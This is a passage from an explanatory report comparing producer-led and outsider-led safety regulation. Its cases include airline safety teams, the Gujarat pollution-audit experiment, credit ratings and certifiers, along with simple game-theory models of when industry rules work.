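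This method favours cheap measures that need no new regulation. Requiring consensus also makes it hard to adopt a project that would cost one member a lot and mostly benefit others. AeroSafety World defended the selection, arguing that the rejected measures would have been extremely expensive and added little safety.

### A warning about the mountain ahead

Airliners had carried ground warning devices since the 1970s. The early ones measured the distance straight down, so a crew flying toward a steep mountain might have only a few seconds to react. In December 1995 an American Airlines crew approaching Cali, Colombia, at night turned off course among mountains. The warning sounded about 12 seconds before the crash, which killed 159 people.

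A newer device, the terrain awareness and warning system, compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the ground, so it can warn pilots about a mountain ahead, often with 30 seconds or more to spare. In its 1997 agenda, the industry called for airlines to install it, and CAST made it one of its first projects. In March 2000 the FAA made it compulsory, giving airlines until 2005 to fit it to their existing aircraft.

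The FAA later said the system had helped to nearly eliminate this kind of crash among US passenger airlines. A manufacturer had invented the system before CAST existed, and a federal rule ensured that every airline bought it. CAST helped promote it in between, and it is hard to say how much longer adoption would have taken without that help.

### Reports without punishment

As crashes became rarer, CAST had fewer to study, so it turned to mistakes that had ended safely. The people who knew most about these mistakes were often those who had made them, and a pilot who expects a fine or suspension has good reason to say nothing. The FAA's *Key Federal Aviation Administration Safety Programs* (2016) acknowledged that fear of punishment could lead an operator to hide an honest mistake.

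In the late 1990s the FAA began setting up programmes that let airline employees report safety problems without punishment. The programmes now cover pilots, cabin crew, mechanics, dispatchers and air traffic controllers. The protection does not extend to reckless or deliberate violations.

The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) describes a 2017 case in which an airline crew landed on a taxiway at an airport without a control tower. The pilots reported themselves and explained that they had seen only the taxiway lights. A flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights. If the pilots had kept quiet, another crew could have made the same mistake.

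Airlines also collect data from their aircraft's flight recorders. Since about 2007, a programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing has pooled this data with employees' reports and government records. By 2018 it had 46 member airlines, and the operators supplying its data accounted for 99 percent of US commercial airline operations.

Pooling data helps airlines notice rare problems. If a fault occurs once in a million flights, an airline with 200,000 flights a year would see it about once every five years and might think it was a fluke. A programme covering 10 million flights a year would record about ten cases each year.

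The pooled data revealed a problem with the terrain warning system itself. Pilots thought some of its warnings were wrong or overcautious, and had started to pay less attention to them. Analysts worked out what set off the system when the aircraft was in no danger, CAST adopted two measures to correct it, and pilots reported fewer false warnings. CAST found this problem without waiting for a fatal accident, which is a good reason to study incidents as well as accidents.

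Airlines also feared that reports would reach newspapers. The FAA's 2001 rule, *Protection of Voluntarily Submitted Information*, let the agency keep such reports from the public. INPO, the nuclear operators' body, had made a similar trade-off by keeping its plant grades secret.

### How much of the improvement was CAST's doing?

The risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008, according to the FAA. CAST's analysts estimated a 73 percent reduction by late 2007, but their figure is a calculation of how much of the old risk CAST's projects should have removed. It depends on the members' own judgement of how well each measure worked, and can only include dangers that had already caused an accident on the list.

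The FAA's 2018 account attributes the fall to CAST's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". Its 2016 document does the same in one passage but credits CAST alone in another. The shared explanation is easier to defend, because new airliners with better automation were replacing old ones throughout the period and some of CAST's own projects relied on federal rules.

Congress's auditor, the GAO, pointed out in *Aviation Safety* (2000) that fatal accidents were too rare to show whether any single safety measure was working. It recommended tracking other indicators. Five teams had started to carry out measures under the FAA's wider safety programme, but only one had developed such indicators. The system for tracking the airline projects was also too vague to show whether members were doing what they had agreed to do.

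Some of the improvement may have been luck, because the Gore commission set its goal after an unusually bad few years and the next few would probably have been better anyway. But luck can't explain such a large and lasting change. Between February 2009 and January 2025, accidents on US passenger airlines, excluding small commuter planes, killed only two passengers.

Flying was also becoming safer in the rest of the world. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has found that a passenger's risk of dying on a flight has roughly halved every decade since the late 1960s. If the United States had followed that trend, its risk would have fallen by 50 percent in ten years. It fell by 83 percent, to about a third of the level the trend predicts. CAST may have had a large effect, but other changes in American aviation could account for part of the difference.

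CAST was probably worth the money even if it deserves only a little of the credit. Its analysts estimated the plan's cost at $540 million over 13 years and expected it to save more than $670 million a year in accident costs. Even a tenth of those savings would come to about $870 million over the 13 years.

### Boeing's engineers and the 737 MAX

CAST's original method was based on past accidents, and the auditors had warned in 2000 that future accidents might be different. A new aircraft can introduce a danger that is not in accident records. A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. In both, a false reading from a single sensor caused flight control software to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manuals.

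The FAA, not CAST, approves new aircraft. It has long let manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf because it has too few engineers to do it all. The agency used to appoint these employees individually, and they reported to it. In 2009 Boeing adopted an arrangement under which the company selected and managed them.

This put the employees in a difficult position. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that several of the employees had known about a 2012 simulator test and had not told the FAA. In that test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and found the result catastrophic.

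Delegation was only one of the causes. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived FAA officials about the software, so the agency was also misinformed about work it had not delegated. After the first crash, the FAA calculated that without a fix the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. In January 2020, a committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded that the certification system was effective overall and should keep delegation.

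Congress kept this arrangement, but a December 2020 law required the FAA to approve each employee a manufacturer chose for the work and banned managers from interfering with those employees.

Neither crash affected the American safety statistics, because neither airline was American. Less than three months before the Lion Air crash, the FAA had announced that deaths per passenger in US commercial aviation had fallen by 95 percent in 20 years. The figure fairly measured the risk on US flights, but it did not cover people abroad who flew on FAA-certified aircraft.

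### The collision over the Potomac

On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter collided with an American Airlines regional jet that was about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. It was the deadliest US aviation accident since November 2001, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). The NTSB investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot order them.

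The NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), put much of the blame on where the FAA had placed a helicopter route. A helicopter at the route's maximum height of 200 feet could pass only about 75 feet below an airliner landing on one of the runways. Controllers relied on pilots to see and avoid each other, even at night against city lights.

Evidence of the danger was spread across several collections of reports. The NTSB counted the close calls between airplanes and helicopters near the airport in each:

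| Reports | Who had access | Close calls |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' voluntary reports | Airlines and the pooled data programme | 85 (2020–2024) |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | FAA and the pooled data programme | 26 (2011–2023) |
| Controllers' compulsory reports | FAA and the pooled data programme | 90 (2013–2024) |
| NASA's confidential reporting system | Public | 33 (1988–2024) |
| Army near-miss reports | Army only | 0 (2019–2025) |

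Radar data showed far more close encounters. Between October 2021 and December 2024, airliners and helicopters came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times, and in 85 of those cases they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically. Many of these encounters may have been harmless, since the data do not show whether the pilots could see each other. The FAA did not routinely combine and analyse such data.

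The danger is easier to see in hindsight. The airport looked better than average on one common measure, how often collision-avoidance systems ordered pilots to climb or descend. It had 13.9 such orders per 10,000 flights, against 21.7 nationally. An analyst who ranked airports by this measure would have looked at more than 100 others first.

The Army knew even less. The Department of Defense had belonged to CAST for more than 25 years, and its policy required the Army to monitor flight data for safety, but nobody had funded the monitoring for these helicopters. FAA radar data later showed that 260 of 523 helicopter flights along the relevant stretch of the route had exceeded the height limit at least once. The investigators named the lack of effective data sharing and analysis as a contributing factor.

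Better sharing might not have been enough, because the FAA already had warnings. Air traffic control staff had repeatedly raised concerns, but the agency had not acted. Its own rules called for annual reviews of helicopter routes, but it could not produce records of any for Washington. Before 2007, CAST had also included midair collisions in a study of remaining risks.

A joint body depends on each member to deal with the hazards it controls. When an airline ignores a danger, the FAA can force it to act. In Washington the FAA was running the hazardous operation, and its industry partners could not force it to act. The NTSB had already asked for better traffic displays in cockpits, without success. Six weeks after the collision, the NTSB issued an urgent recommendation to close a stretch of the route whenever aircraft were using the conflicting runway. The FAA removed that stretch from its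 charts three days later.

Some of the problems have continued. A National Academies committee reviewed recordings from four days in November 2026 and found that the airport's controllers had not assigned altitudes to any helicopters, according to AIN's *Task Group* (2026). The FAA had also put "should" before each altitude on the helicopter chart, which in FAA usage makes the altitude optional, although the Army's agreement with the FAA still treated the altitudes as compulsory.

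### The US Aviation Safety Team

CAST is now part of the US Aviation Safety Team (USAST), which also oversees similar teams for private flying and helicopters. FAA's *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST)* (2025) explains that USAST grew out of the board that ran the pooled data programme. Like CAST, USAST has one chair from industry and one from government. Members submit possible hazards to a shared registry. If USAST confirms that a hazard affects more than one organisation, it can assign it to one of the teams, which develops voluntary measures.

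In October 2026 the FAA finalised an order that generally exempts what members share from public records requests. The exemption doesn't apply to possible crimes, falsified information or reckless conduct (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*). It covers information about whether members have carried out the recommended measures, so passengers may be unable to find out which airlines have adopted them.

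CAST's measures are voluntary, but airlines know that their regulator, the FAA, helped to write them. Since 2018, scheduled US airlines have also had to run a formal system for finding and managing risks, and FAA inspectors can watch an airline more closely if it has not considered a risk that CAST identified.

The new structure could help with a hazard like the one in Washington, because the helicopter and airline teams now report to the same body. The FAA has also made one organisation responsible for the safety management that five of its branches used to handle separately. But the registry does not oblige the FAA to act when the hazard is in its own air traffic system. The notice's non-exhaustive list of participants does not include the armed forces.

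## Does it matter who chooses and pays the inspector?

The effects of CAST, INPO and the 1966 car safety law are hard to measure because researchers cannot assign producer-written norms to some industries and outsider-written norms to others, then compare their accidents. But a regulator that oversees hundreds of plants can assign inspectors to them at random. If the plants assigned an independent inspector then do clearly better than the others, the inspector is the most likely reason.

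### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat held such a lottery. Since 1996 its High Court had required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid a private audit firm, which visited three times a year to measure pollution and sent its report to the factory and the state's pollution control board.

An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the board could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Despite these safeguards, auditors, factories and the board all thought the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but taking all the required samples at a textile plant, the most common type of factory, cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably inventing readings.

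*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with a different system, run with the board and covering all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The new rules applied to 233 randomly chosen plants in 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 stayed under the old ones.

The new rules changed several things at once. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges re-checked a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

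Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked some plants still under the old rules, which showed how much their auditors had been lying. The legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that only 7 percent of these plants exceeded it, but the colleges found that 59 percent did. Auditors put 73 percent of plants at between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, where a plant could pass without looking suspiciously clean. The colleges found only 19 percent in that range.

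Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut that to roughly 5 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year and reported more honestly at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement did not come only from honest firms volunteering for the new system.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules were also polluting less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations. For one common measure of organic waste in water, that difference would be about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules also affected the result. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1 percent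 of readings, the estimated reduction fell by almost half.

The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution. The board seldom closed a plant that was slightly over a limit. But when its own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its electricity more than 70 percent of the time. Honest audits reduced pollution where a bad result was likely to bring a serious penalty.

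Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300. They warned that these figures depend on strong assumptions, including an incomplete estimate of plants' cleanup costs.

### Which change made the auditors honest?

The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed, because every plant under the new rules got all of them. For example, it cannot show whether re-checks alone would have worked if factories had still hired their own auditors.

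The accuracy bonus is a partial exception because it started a year after the other changes. Reported pollution at the plants with the new rules had been falling, but it jumped when the bonus began. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest, but the researchers did not assign it at random, and something else could have changed at the same time. Tentative evidence suggests that the re-checks helped too. Towards the end of the study, audit firms that had recently had a reading re-checked became more accurate at plants under the old rules, perhaps because they realised that someone might check those too.

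Duflo and colleagues argued that each change depended on the others. Auditors who were paid more but not re-checked could have taken the extra money and kept inventing readings. If auditors had been re-checked but not randomly assigned, those known for leniency would still have attracted clients.

A reform in Italy comes closer to isolating the effect of who chooses the inspector. Italian towns must have professional auditors review their budgets, and mayors used to pick the auditors. In 2011 the national government decided to choose them by lottery, but did not change the rules on their pay and duties. Each town switched when its auditor's term ended, between 2012 and 2015, so Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, could compare towns that had switched with towns still waiting.

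Before the reform, 31 percent of auditors lived in the town they audited and 7 percent shared a surname with a local politician. Both figures fell to 1 percent or less. Towns with a randomly chosen auditor increased their budget surplus by 8 percent and their debt repayments by 9 percent, mainly by collecting more property tax. The effects were larger where local politicians probably had the most influence over the auditor before the reform.

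Changing who chose the auditor therefore made a difference even though the pay rules stayed the same. But the lottery also made it almost impossible for a mayor to reappoint a friendly auditor, and it brought in thousands of new auditors, so the Italian reform too changed several things at once. Some of the towns it affected disliked it, and in 2019 large municipalities won back the right to choose the head of their audit committee.

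### Workplace inspections in California

Government inspectors are a more familiar alternative to auditors hired by the firm. Their effect is hard to measure because they often visit a workplace after an accident. Injuries tend to fall after an unusually bad year anyway, so an inspection can look effective even if it had no effect.

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some companies in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these companies with 409 similar ones that the agency had not chosen. The study counted injuries from workers' compensation claims because inspections often lead companies to keep fuller injury records, which can make them look more dangerous.

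Inspected companies had 9.4 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower injury costs. Levine (2012) told a congressional subcommittee that the improvement seemed to last at least five years. The study found no significant effect on jobs, pay or sales, though the sales estimate was imprecise, with a range from a fall of about 8 percent to a rise of about 9 percent. By 2006, 4.4 percent of the inspected companies had closed, compared with 5.6 percent of the others.

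The California study was not quite a randomised experiment, because the researchers did not have the list from which the agency had drawn the companies and had to build their own comparison group. The Department of Labor's review therefore rated the evidence as moderate, but noted that injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

The same three researchers later studied a federal programme that did use a lottery. According to Arnold Ventures, a foundation that funds such trials, the programme targeted workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate. An inspection prevented about 9 percent of serious injuries over the next five years, close to the result in California.

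Neither study compared government inspectors with inspectors the companies hired. The studies show that inspectors can reduce injuries when the company neither chooses nor pays them, but they don't show that hired inspectors would have done worse. The evidence on hired inspectors comes from Gujarat and from finance.

### Credit ratings before 2008

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Three American agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, produce about 98 percent of ratings by some accounts. Investors once paid for the ratings, but since about 1970 the organisations that issue the debt have paid for most of them.

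In the 2000s, banks bundled thousands of home loans into securities and paid credit rating agencies to rate them. Many pension funds and other investors could buy only highly rated securities, so banks needed good ratings to sell to them. If one agency seemed too strict, a bank could go to another. The agencies gave top ratings to many securities backed by risky loans, then downgraded large numbers of them from July 2007 as borrowers stopped paying.

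After a two-year investigation of Moody's and S&P, the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that the agencies' analysts had known mortgage lending was getting riskier. In its 2011 report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, it also noted that accurate ratings would have discouraged investors and reduced the agencies' profits. The subcommittee thought the agencies' mass downgrades were perhaps the most important immediate trigger of the crisis, Insurance Journal (2011) reported. It linked inaccurate ratings to $2.1 trillion in losses and writedowns worldwide, according to Treasury & Risk's *Big spenders rank higher* (2011), although the ratings were only one cause.

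S&P's chief executive, Deven Sharma, defended the agencies before Congress in 2008 by saying that "virtually no one" had foreseen what happened, according to *Rating agencies "sold their souls"*. Many investors and regulators did also misjudge the housing market, but some people inside the agencies had doubts. *Rating agencies conflicts of interests revealed in SEC report* quotes an email in which one of them hoped to be "wealthy and retired by the time this house of cards falters".

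Emails show that some staff were worried, but they don't show that fees caused the bad ratings. Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite are better evidence on that question. Günter Strobl and Han Xia compared ratings of the same companies by an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid one. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. John Griffin and Dragon Tang found that, within a single agency, the team that monitored existing securities judged them more accurately than the team that won new business. Neither study was an experiment, but both fit the idea that fees distorted judgement.

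Issuers had been paying for ratings for decades before the mortgage disaster, so the method of payment cannot be the whole explanation. Mortgage securities were also new and complicated, and a few banks supplied much of the business. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that banks shopped for lenient agencies and that this inflated ratings. But he uses a historical test to argue that removing this incentive would not be enough to make ratings more accurate. An agency with no reason to flatter an issuer may still lack a reason to work hard, which an accuracy bonus like the one in Gujarat could provide.

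Congress left the agencies' business model largely alone in its 2010 financial reform. Alexander and Ahmad point out in *Ratings under fire* that payment by issuers also has the practical advantage of giving the agencies access to confidential information.

### Certifiers that kept their standing

Payment by the inspected firm does not always ruin an inspector. Underwriters Laboratories kept its reputation when manufacturers' fees replaced the insurers' money. Shipowners choose and pay classification societies, such as Lloyd's Register, to check that their ships are sound, and insurers and ports have relied on the results for well over a century.

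An inspector with a thousand small clients may find it easier to be strict, because losing one takes away little income. Gujarat's auditors had many potential clients, but this did not keep them honest. Nearly all of those clients wanted a lenient report, so an auditor who lost one for being strict would probably have trouble finding another.

Who chooses and pays the inspector matters less than whether anyone who relies on the certificate can refuse a bad one. A shop that doubts a laboratory's mark can stop stocking the product, and an insurer can refuse to cover a ship approved by a careless classification society. Manufacturers and shipowners then have a reason to pay for a certificate that people trust. In Gujarat, the pollution board barely read the audits, so factories had little reason to pay more for an honest one. Even there, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors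 with a reputation for accuracy could charge more.

Later checks can also expose a careless certifier. Port inspectors in Europe and Canada examine visiting ships and publish how often they detain those approved by each classification society. Weak checks let the French company Poly Implant Prothèse fill breast implants with unapproved industrial silicone for years, although TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier it paid, had approved its quality system. TÜV Rheinland announced its visits in advance, so the company could hide the silicone. French government inspectors exposed the fraud in 2010, and in 2013 the European Commission told certifiers of medical devices to make unannounced visits.

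Liability gives a certifier another reason to be careful. After the tanker *Erika* broke up off Brittany in 1999, French courts convicted RINA, the Italian society that had certified it. American rating agencies had less to fear from lawsuits before 2008, because courts often treated ratings as opinions protected by the right to free speech.

No experiment has tested these protections, and the certifiers that kept their reputations may simply have been better run. Still, the rating agencies lacked most of these protections in the mortgage market. The agencies depended on a few large banks, many investors had to use their ratings, and the agencies seldom had to pay for mistakes.

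### Using the results elsewhere

The evidence gives any industry that relies on audits good reason not to let firms choose their own auditors. It also supports paying auditors a fixed fee that covers the cost of the work, re-checking some of their findings and penalising firms that fail. Gujarat's board approved changes along these lines in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funded the research. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that also require random assignment of auditors but leave fees to later guidelines.

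Re-checks work only if a second inspector can tell that the first was wrong. Suppose a firm offers an auditor $1,000 for a false pass, and an auditor caught lying would lose $10,000 in future work. If re-checks catch one lie in five, the expected loss is $2,000, which is more than the bribe. If they catch only one in twenty, it falls to $500 and lying is profitable. A second team can measure a factory's waste water a few days after the first, but two honest experts may disagree about whether a company has a good safety culture. An auditor who underestimates the chance of a rare disaster may also have retired before anyone finds out.

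Random assignment has drawbacks where inspectors need to know a firm well. Vannutelli found that the benefits in Italy grew with the auditors' expertise, so randomly assigning an independent but inexperienced auditor may achieve little. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where it takes time to learn how a client works. They also measured their reform for only two years, and warned that the people re-checking the audits might eventually collude with the auditors.

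A lottery also needs enough competent inspectors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, and Italy had more than 150,000 registered accountants. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on independent safety evaluations of frontier AI. An industry with few inspectors can instead have a single compulsory supervisor, such as FINRA in the United States, which brokers fund but cannot replace with a more lenient one.

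## What separates the cases where producers' rules worked from those that needed outsiders?

Independent inspectors can help enforce a rule, but someone has to write a strict rule first. Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island and chemical companies after Bhopal both feared for their industry's reputation. The nuclear operators held one another to strict standards, while the chemical companies wrote weak codes.

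### What a rival's accident costs

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that people who share a fishery or a forest can sometimes agree on rules that stop them from ruining it. Barnett and King argued in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008) that firms in an industry share a reputation in a similar way.

Barnett and King measured how one firm's accident affected the share prices of other companies with chemical operations. They studied 92 accidents at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000, each of which killed or injured someone, and tracked share prices for five days after each one. Before Bhopal, an average accident cut the share prices of other firms in the same line of business by about 0.3 percent. The loss was about 1.1 percent between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, and negligible after Responsible Care began. Over the whole period, the company that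 had the accident lost about 1.4 percent, so in the years after Bhopal a rival's accident could lower a company's share price almost as much as its own.

Carmakers share losses too. Barnett and King cite a 1985 study by Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman, which found that when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more market value than the company making the recall.

Responsible Care seems to have protected the industry's reputation without making its members cleaner. After it began, accidents at member companies did less damage to other companies' share prices, whether or not those companies were members. Barnett and King suggest that openness was the reason, since members gave thousands of plant tours and their association spent millions on advertising. But they did not measure how much each company told the public. Another possible explanation is that investors stopped thinking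 about Bhopal, though a statistical test for fading memory found no significant effect. If Barnett and King are right, a shared reputation gives firms a reason to act together, but the firms may spend their money on publicity rather than on becoming cleaner.

### Five firms and a precaution

Suppose an industry has five firms. A precaution would cost each firm $40 million a year and cut its yearly chance of a disaster by one percentage point. A disaster at any firm costs every firm $2 billion.

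A firm that takes the precaution alone spends $40 million to avoid an expected loss of $20 million (1 percent of $2 billion), so it ends up $20 million worse off. If all five firms take it, each avoids an expected loss of $100 million and gains $60 million after the cost of its own precaution. But a free rider gains $80 million if the other four take the precaution.

| | Other four decline | Other four comply |
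|---|---|---|
| **Firm complies** | Loses $20 million | Gains $60 million |
| **Firm declines** | No change | Gains $80 million |

A firm is $20 million a year better off without the precaution, whatever the other firms do. A producers' body can change this only if breaking its rule costs a firm more than that.

The necessary penalty grows with the number of firms. If fifty firms shared the same $10 billion loss, a disaster would cost each firm $200 million, and its own precaution would save it only $2 million a year. The penalty would have to exceed $38 million, and the body would have to watch ten times as many firms.

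The penalty must also reach firms that leave. Lenox points out that a company in a voluntary scheme can escape punishment by resigning. A utility that left INPO would still have had to satisfy its insurer and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whereas a company that left Responsible Care could go on selling chemicals.

Firms may be less calculating than the example assumes. *Policing Pollution* (Gunningham 1994), a study of Responsible Care in Australia and the United States, describes an "assurance problem", in which many firms would willingly pay a fair share if they were confident that their rivals were paying too. Reliable inspections might then achieve much of what a fine would. INPO's president gave chief executives this assurance when he told them every plant's grade, while Responsible Care relied on companies to assess themselves. Gunningham still thought moral pressure alone would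 fail, because some firms would cheat and put the honest ones at a disadvantage.

He was especially doubtful about small companies. They often had the oldest and dirtiest plants, the least money to replace them and no well-known name to protect. In Australia, an association that represented many of them withdrew from Responsible Care, partly because of the cost. Suppose one of the five firms is small and would lose only $100 million in a disaster. Even if everyone complied, it would save $5 million a year and spend $40 million. Its precaution would be worth $80 million to the other four, so they could pay for it and still gain. Large chemical companies could also pressure their small suppliers, although Barnett and King found only anecdotal evidence of this.

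Publicity can weaken firms' financial reason to take the precaution. If an advertising campaign halved each firm's loss from a disaster to $1 billion, each firm's gain from full compliance would fall from $60 million to $10 million.

### When the public bears the harm

So far the example has counted only the firms' losses. Suppose each disaster also does $10 billion of harm to the public, and a stronger precaution costs $150 million and again cuts a firm's risk by one percentage point. The precaution is worth $200 million to society (1 percent of $20 billion) but only $100 million to the industry, so even a perfectly united industry with a strong penalty would turn it down.

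Let *n* be the number of firms, *L* the loss to each, *H* the harm to the public and *p* the reduction in risk. An industry body gains from any precaution that costs less than *pnL*, while society gains from any that costs less than *p*(*nL* + *H*). Producers have no financial reason to adopt a precaution that costs between those two amounts.

Economists have modelled the same problem for pollution. In Garvie (1997), *Self-Regulation of Pollution*, an industry association chooses the amount of pollution control that maximises the industry's profit. Customers in the model buy less as they learn more about emissions, so the association has some reason to control them, but only as far as profit requires.

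Courts can close part of the gap by making the firm that caused the disaster pay for the $10 billion of public harm. The stronger precaution would then save that firm $120 million a year and the industry as a whole $200 million. The industry would gain from adopting it, and a penalty of a little over $30 million would deter free riders. Liability works less well if the firm has less than $10 billion to lose.

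Producers' rules are most likely to work when there are few firms, one firm's accident seriously harms the others, firms can't escape penalties for breaking the rules, and the industry itself bears most of the harm. The results of Responsible Care are consistent with the last condition, since the program seems to have reduced accidents, which hurt the companies themselves, but not pollution, which mostly hurt other people.

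Of these conditions, the penalty is the one a scheme's designer can most easily change. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared seven American schemes for enforcing security standards in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They found that schemes with weak leadership, requirements, checks or enforcement worked less well. They also outlined three compliance schemes for AI developers. They thought industry-led certification would give companies the least reason to join, and might set lenient requirements to attract members.

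### What outsiders need

Outsiders can act without the industry's agreement, but they need some way to examine the product. Insurers can buy cars from a dealer and crash them, and researchers can attack Windows on their own computers. An outside inspector can't buy a reactor and test it until it fails, so they need the operator's consent or a law that requires the operator to give them access.

Outsiders also need losses they can count. If a precaution halves the number of accidents, the improvement shows up almost immediately when there were 1,000 similar accidents a year, but takes many decades to detect when there was one every 20 years. Counting losses also helps outsiders justify their own spending. According to Global NCAP's *IIHS crash testing saves 50,000 lives since launch*, the insurers' crash tests saved society nearly $540 billion between 1999 and 2024, almost 900 times what insurers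 paid for them. That estimate is probably too high, and most of the benefit went to people other than insurers. But if insurers received even 1 percent of that amount, they got back almost nine times what they paid.

Finally, somebody with power over the producer has to respond to what the outsider finds. Car buyers responded to crash ratings, and shops and insurers responded to Underwriters Laboratories' label. Buyers have less reason to respond when the victim is someone else, such as a pedestrian. A regulator can step in, but Lewis (2026) warns in *Pedestrian Safety and Vehicle Regulatory Capture* that companies can gain influence over regulators when designs change faster than the rules do. Courts and legislatures also have limited reach abroad. Andrew King did much of the research that found fault with Responsible Care, but he still thinks collective regulation by firms has to be part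 of the solution to world problems, because "firms can regulate where nations cannot" (Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*).

### Scoring the cases

The table shows which conditions each case met, whether the people who set the norm had built or run the product, and what other knowledge they used.

| Case | Producers' conditions met | Outsiders' conditions met | Had they built or run the product? | What they used instead, or as well | Result |
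|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory mutuals | Shared losses, penalty, harm to members | Testing, countable losses | Yes, they owned mills | Records of past fires | Low losses, but among selected members |
| Steam boilers (Hartford) | None | All three, in part | No | Inspections, records of explosions | Many defects found, but laws still needed |
| Electrical goods (Underwriters Laboratories) | None | All three | No | Laboratory tests, factory visits | Probably fewer fires |
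| 1966 car safety law | Few firms, shared losses | Testing, countable losses | No | Crash research, medical records, engineers' existing standards | Far fewer deaths, partly due to the law |
| Insurers' crash tests | Few firms, shared losses | All three | No | A crash laboratory, data on deaths and claims | Safer cars, size of effect uncertain |
| Software flaws | None | Testing, customers who respond | Rarely the product they criticised | Their own attacks on the software | Probably faster patches |
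| Nuclear power (INPO) | All four | None | Yes | Navy practice | Large improvement, shared with the regulator |
| Chemicals (Responsible Care) | Shared losses; harm to producers from accidents only | Countable losses | Yes | Little else in the early years | Perhaps fewer accidents, no less pollution |
| Offshore oil (Center for Offshore Safety) | Shared losses | None | Yes | Outside auditors | Unknown |
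| Stockbrokers (NASD) | Penalty | Countable losses, courts that respond | Yes | A federal supervisor | Mixed |
| Airlines (CAST) | Few firms, shared losses, harm to producers | Countable losses at first | Yes | Accident files, pooled flight data | Large improvement, credit uncertain |

These scores are rough judgements, and it is easy to find conditions that fit once the result is known. The pattern would be more convincing if somebody had scored the industries beforehand.

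American carmakers were few and could suffer from one another's recalls, yet in the 1950s they did not police one another's safety. Drivers bore most of the harm, and no carmaker could punish another for leaving out seat belts. The stockbrokers' association had a strong penalty, but it was not credible because the dealers who profited from wide price gaps had too much influence over whether it was used.

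### Do producers act only after a shock?

Most of the producers' bodies in the table followed a disaster or a new law. Barnett and King cite earlier work, including a 1997 article by Neil Gunningham and Joseph Rees, for the view that firms often come together when a shared problem suddenly gets worse. Maine's lobster industry, for example, began to regulate itself after the fishery's collapse closed important canneries. A threat can also be enough. Hotel owners at Niagara Falls agreed to limit development because it might have spoiled the view that attracted guests.

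The factory mutuals are an exception, because careful mill owners founded them to get cheaper insurance. *A Public Role for the Private Sector* points out that industry associations have long promoted good design, partly to make trade easier and improve the industry's reputation.

In these exceptions, the rules mostly saved producers money or helped them sell their products. The claim holds up better for costly precautions that mainly protect other people, though it may be exaggerated because the historical record is biased towards disasters.

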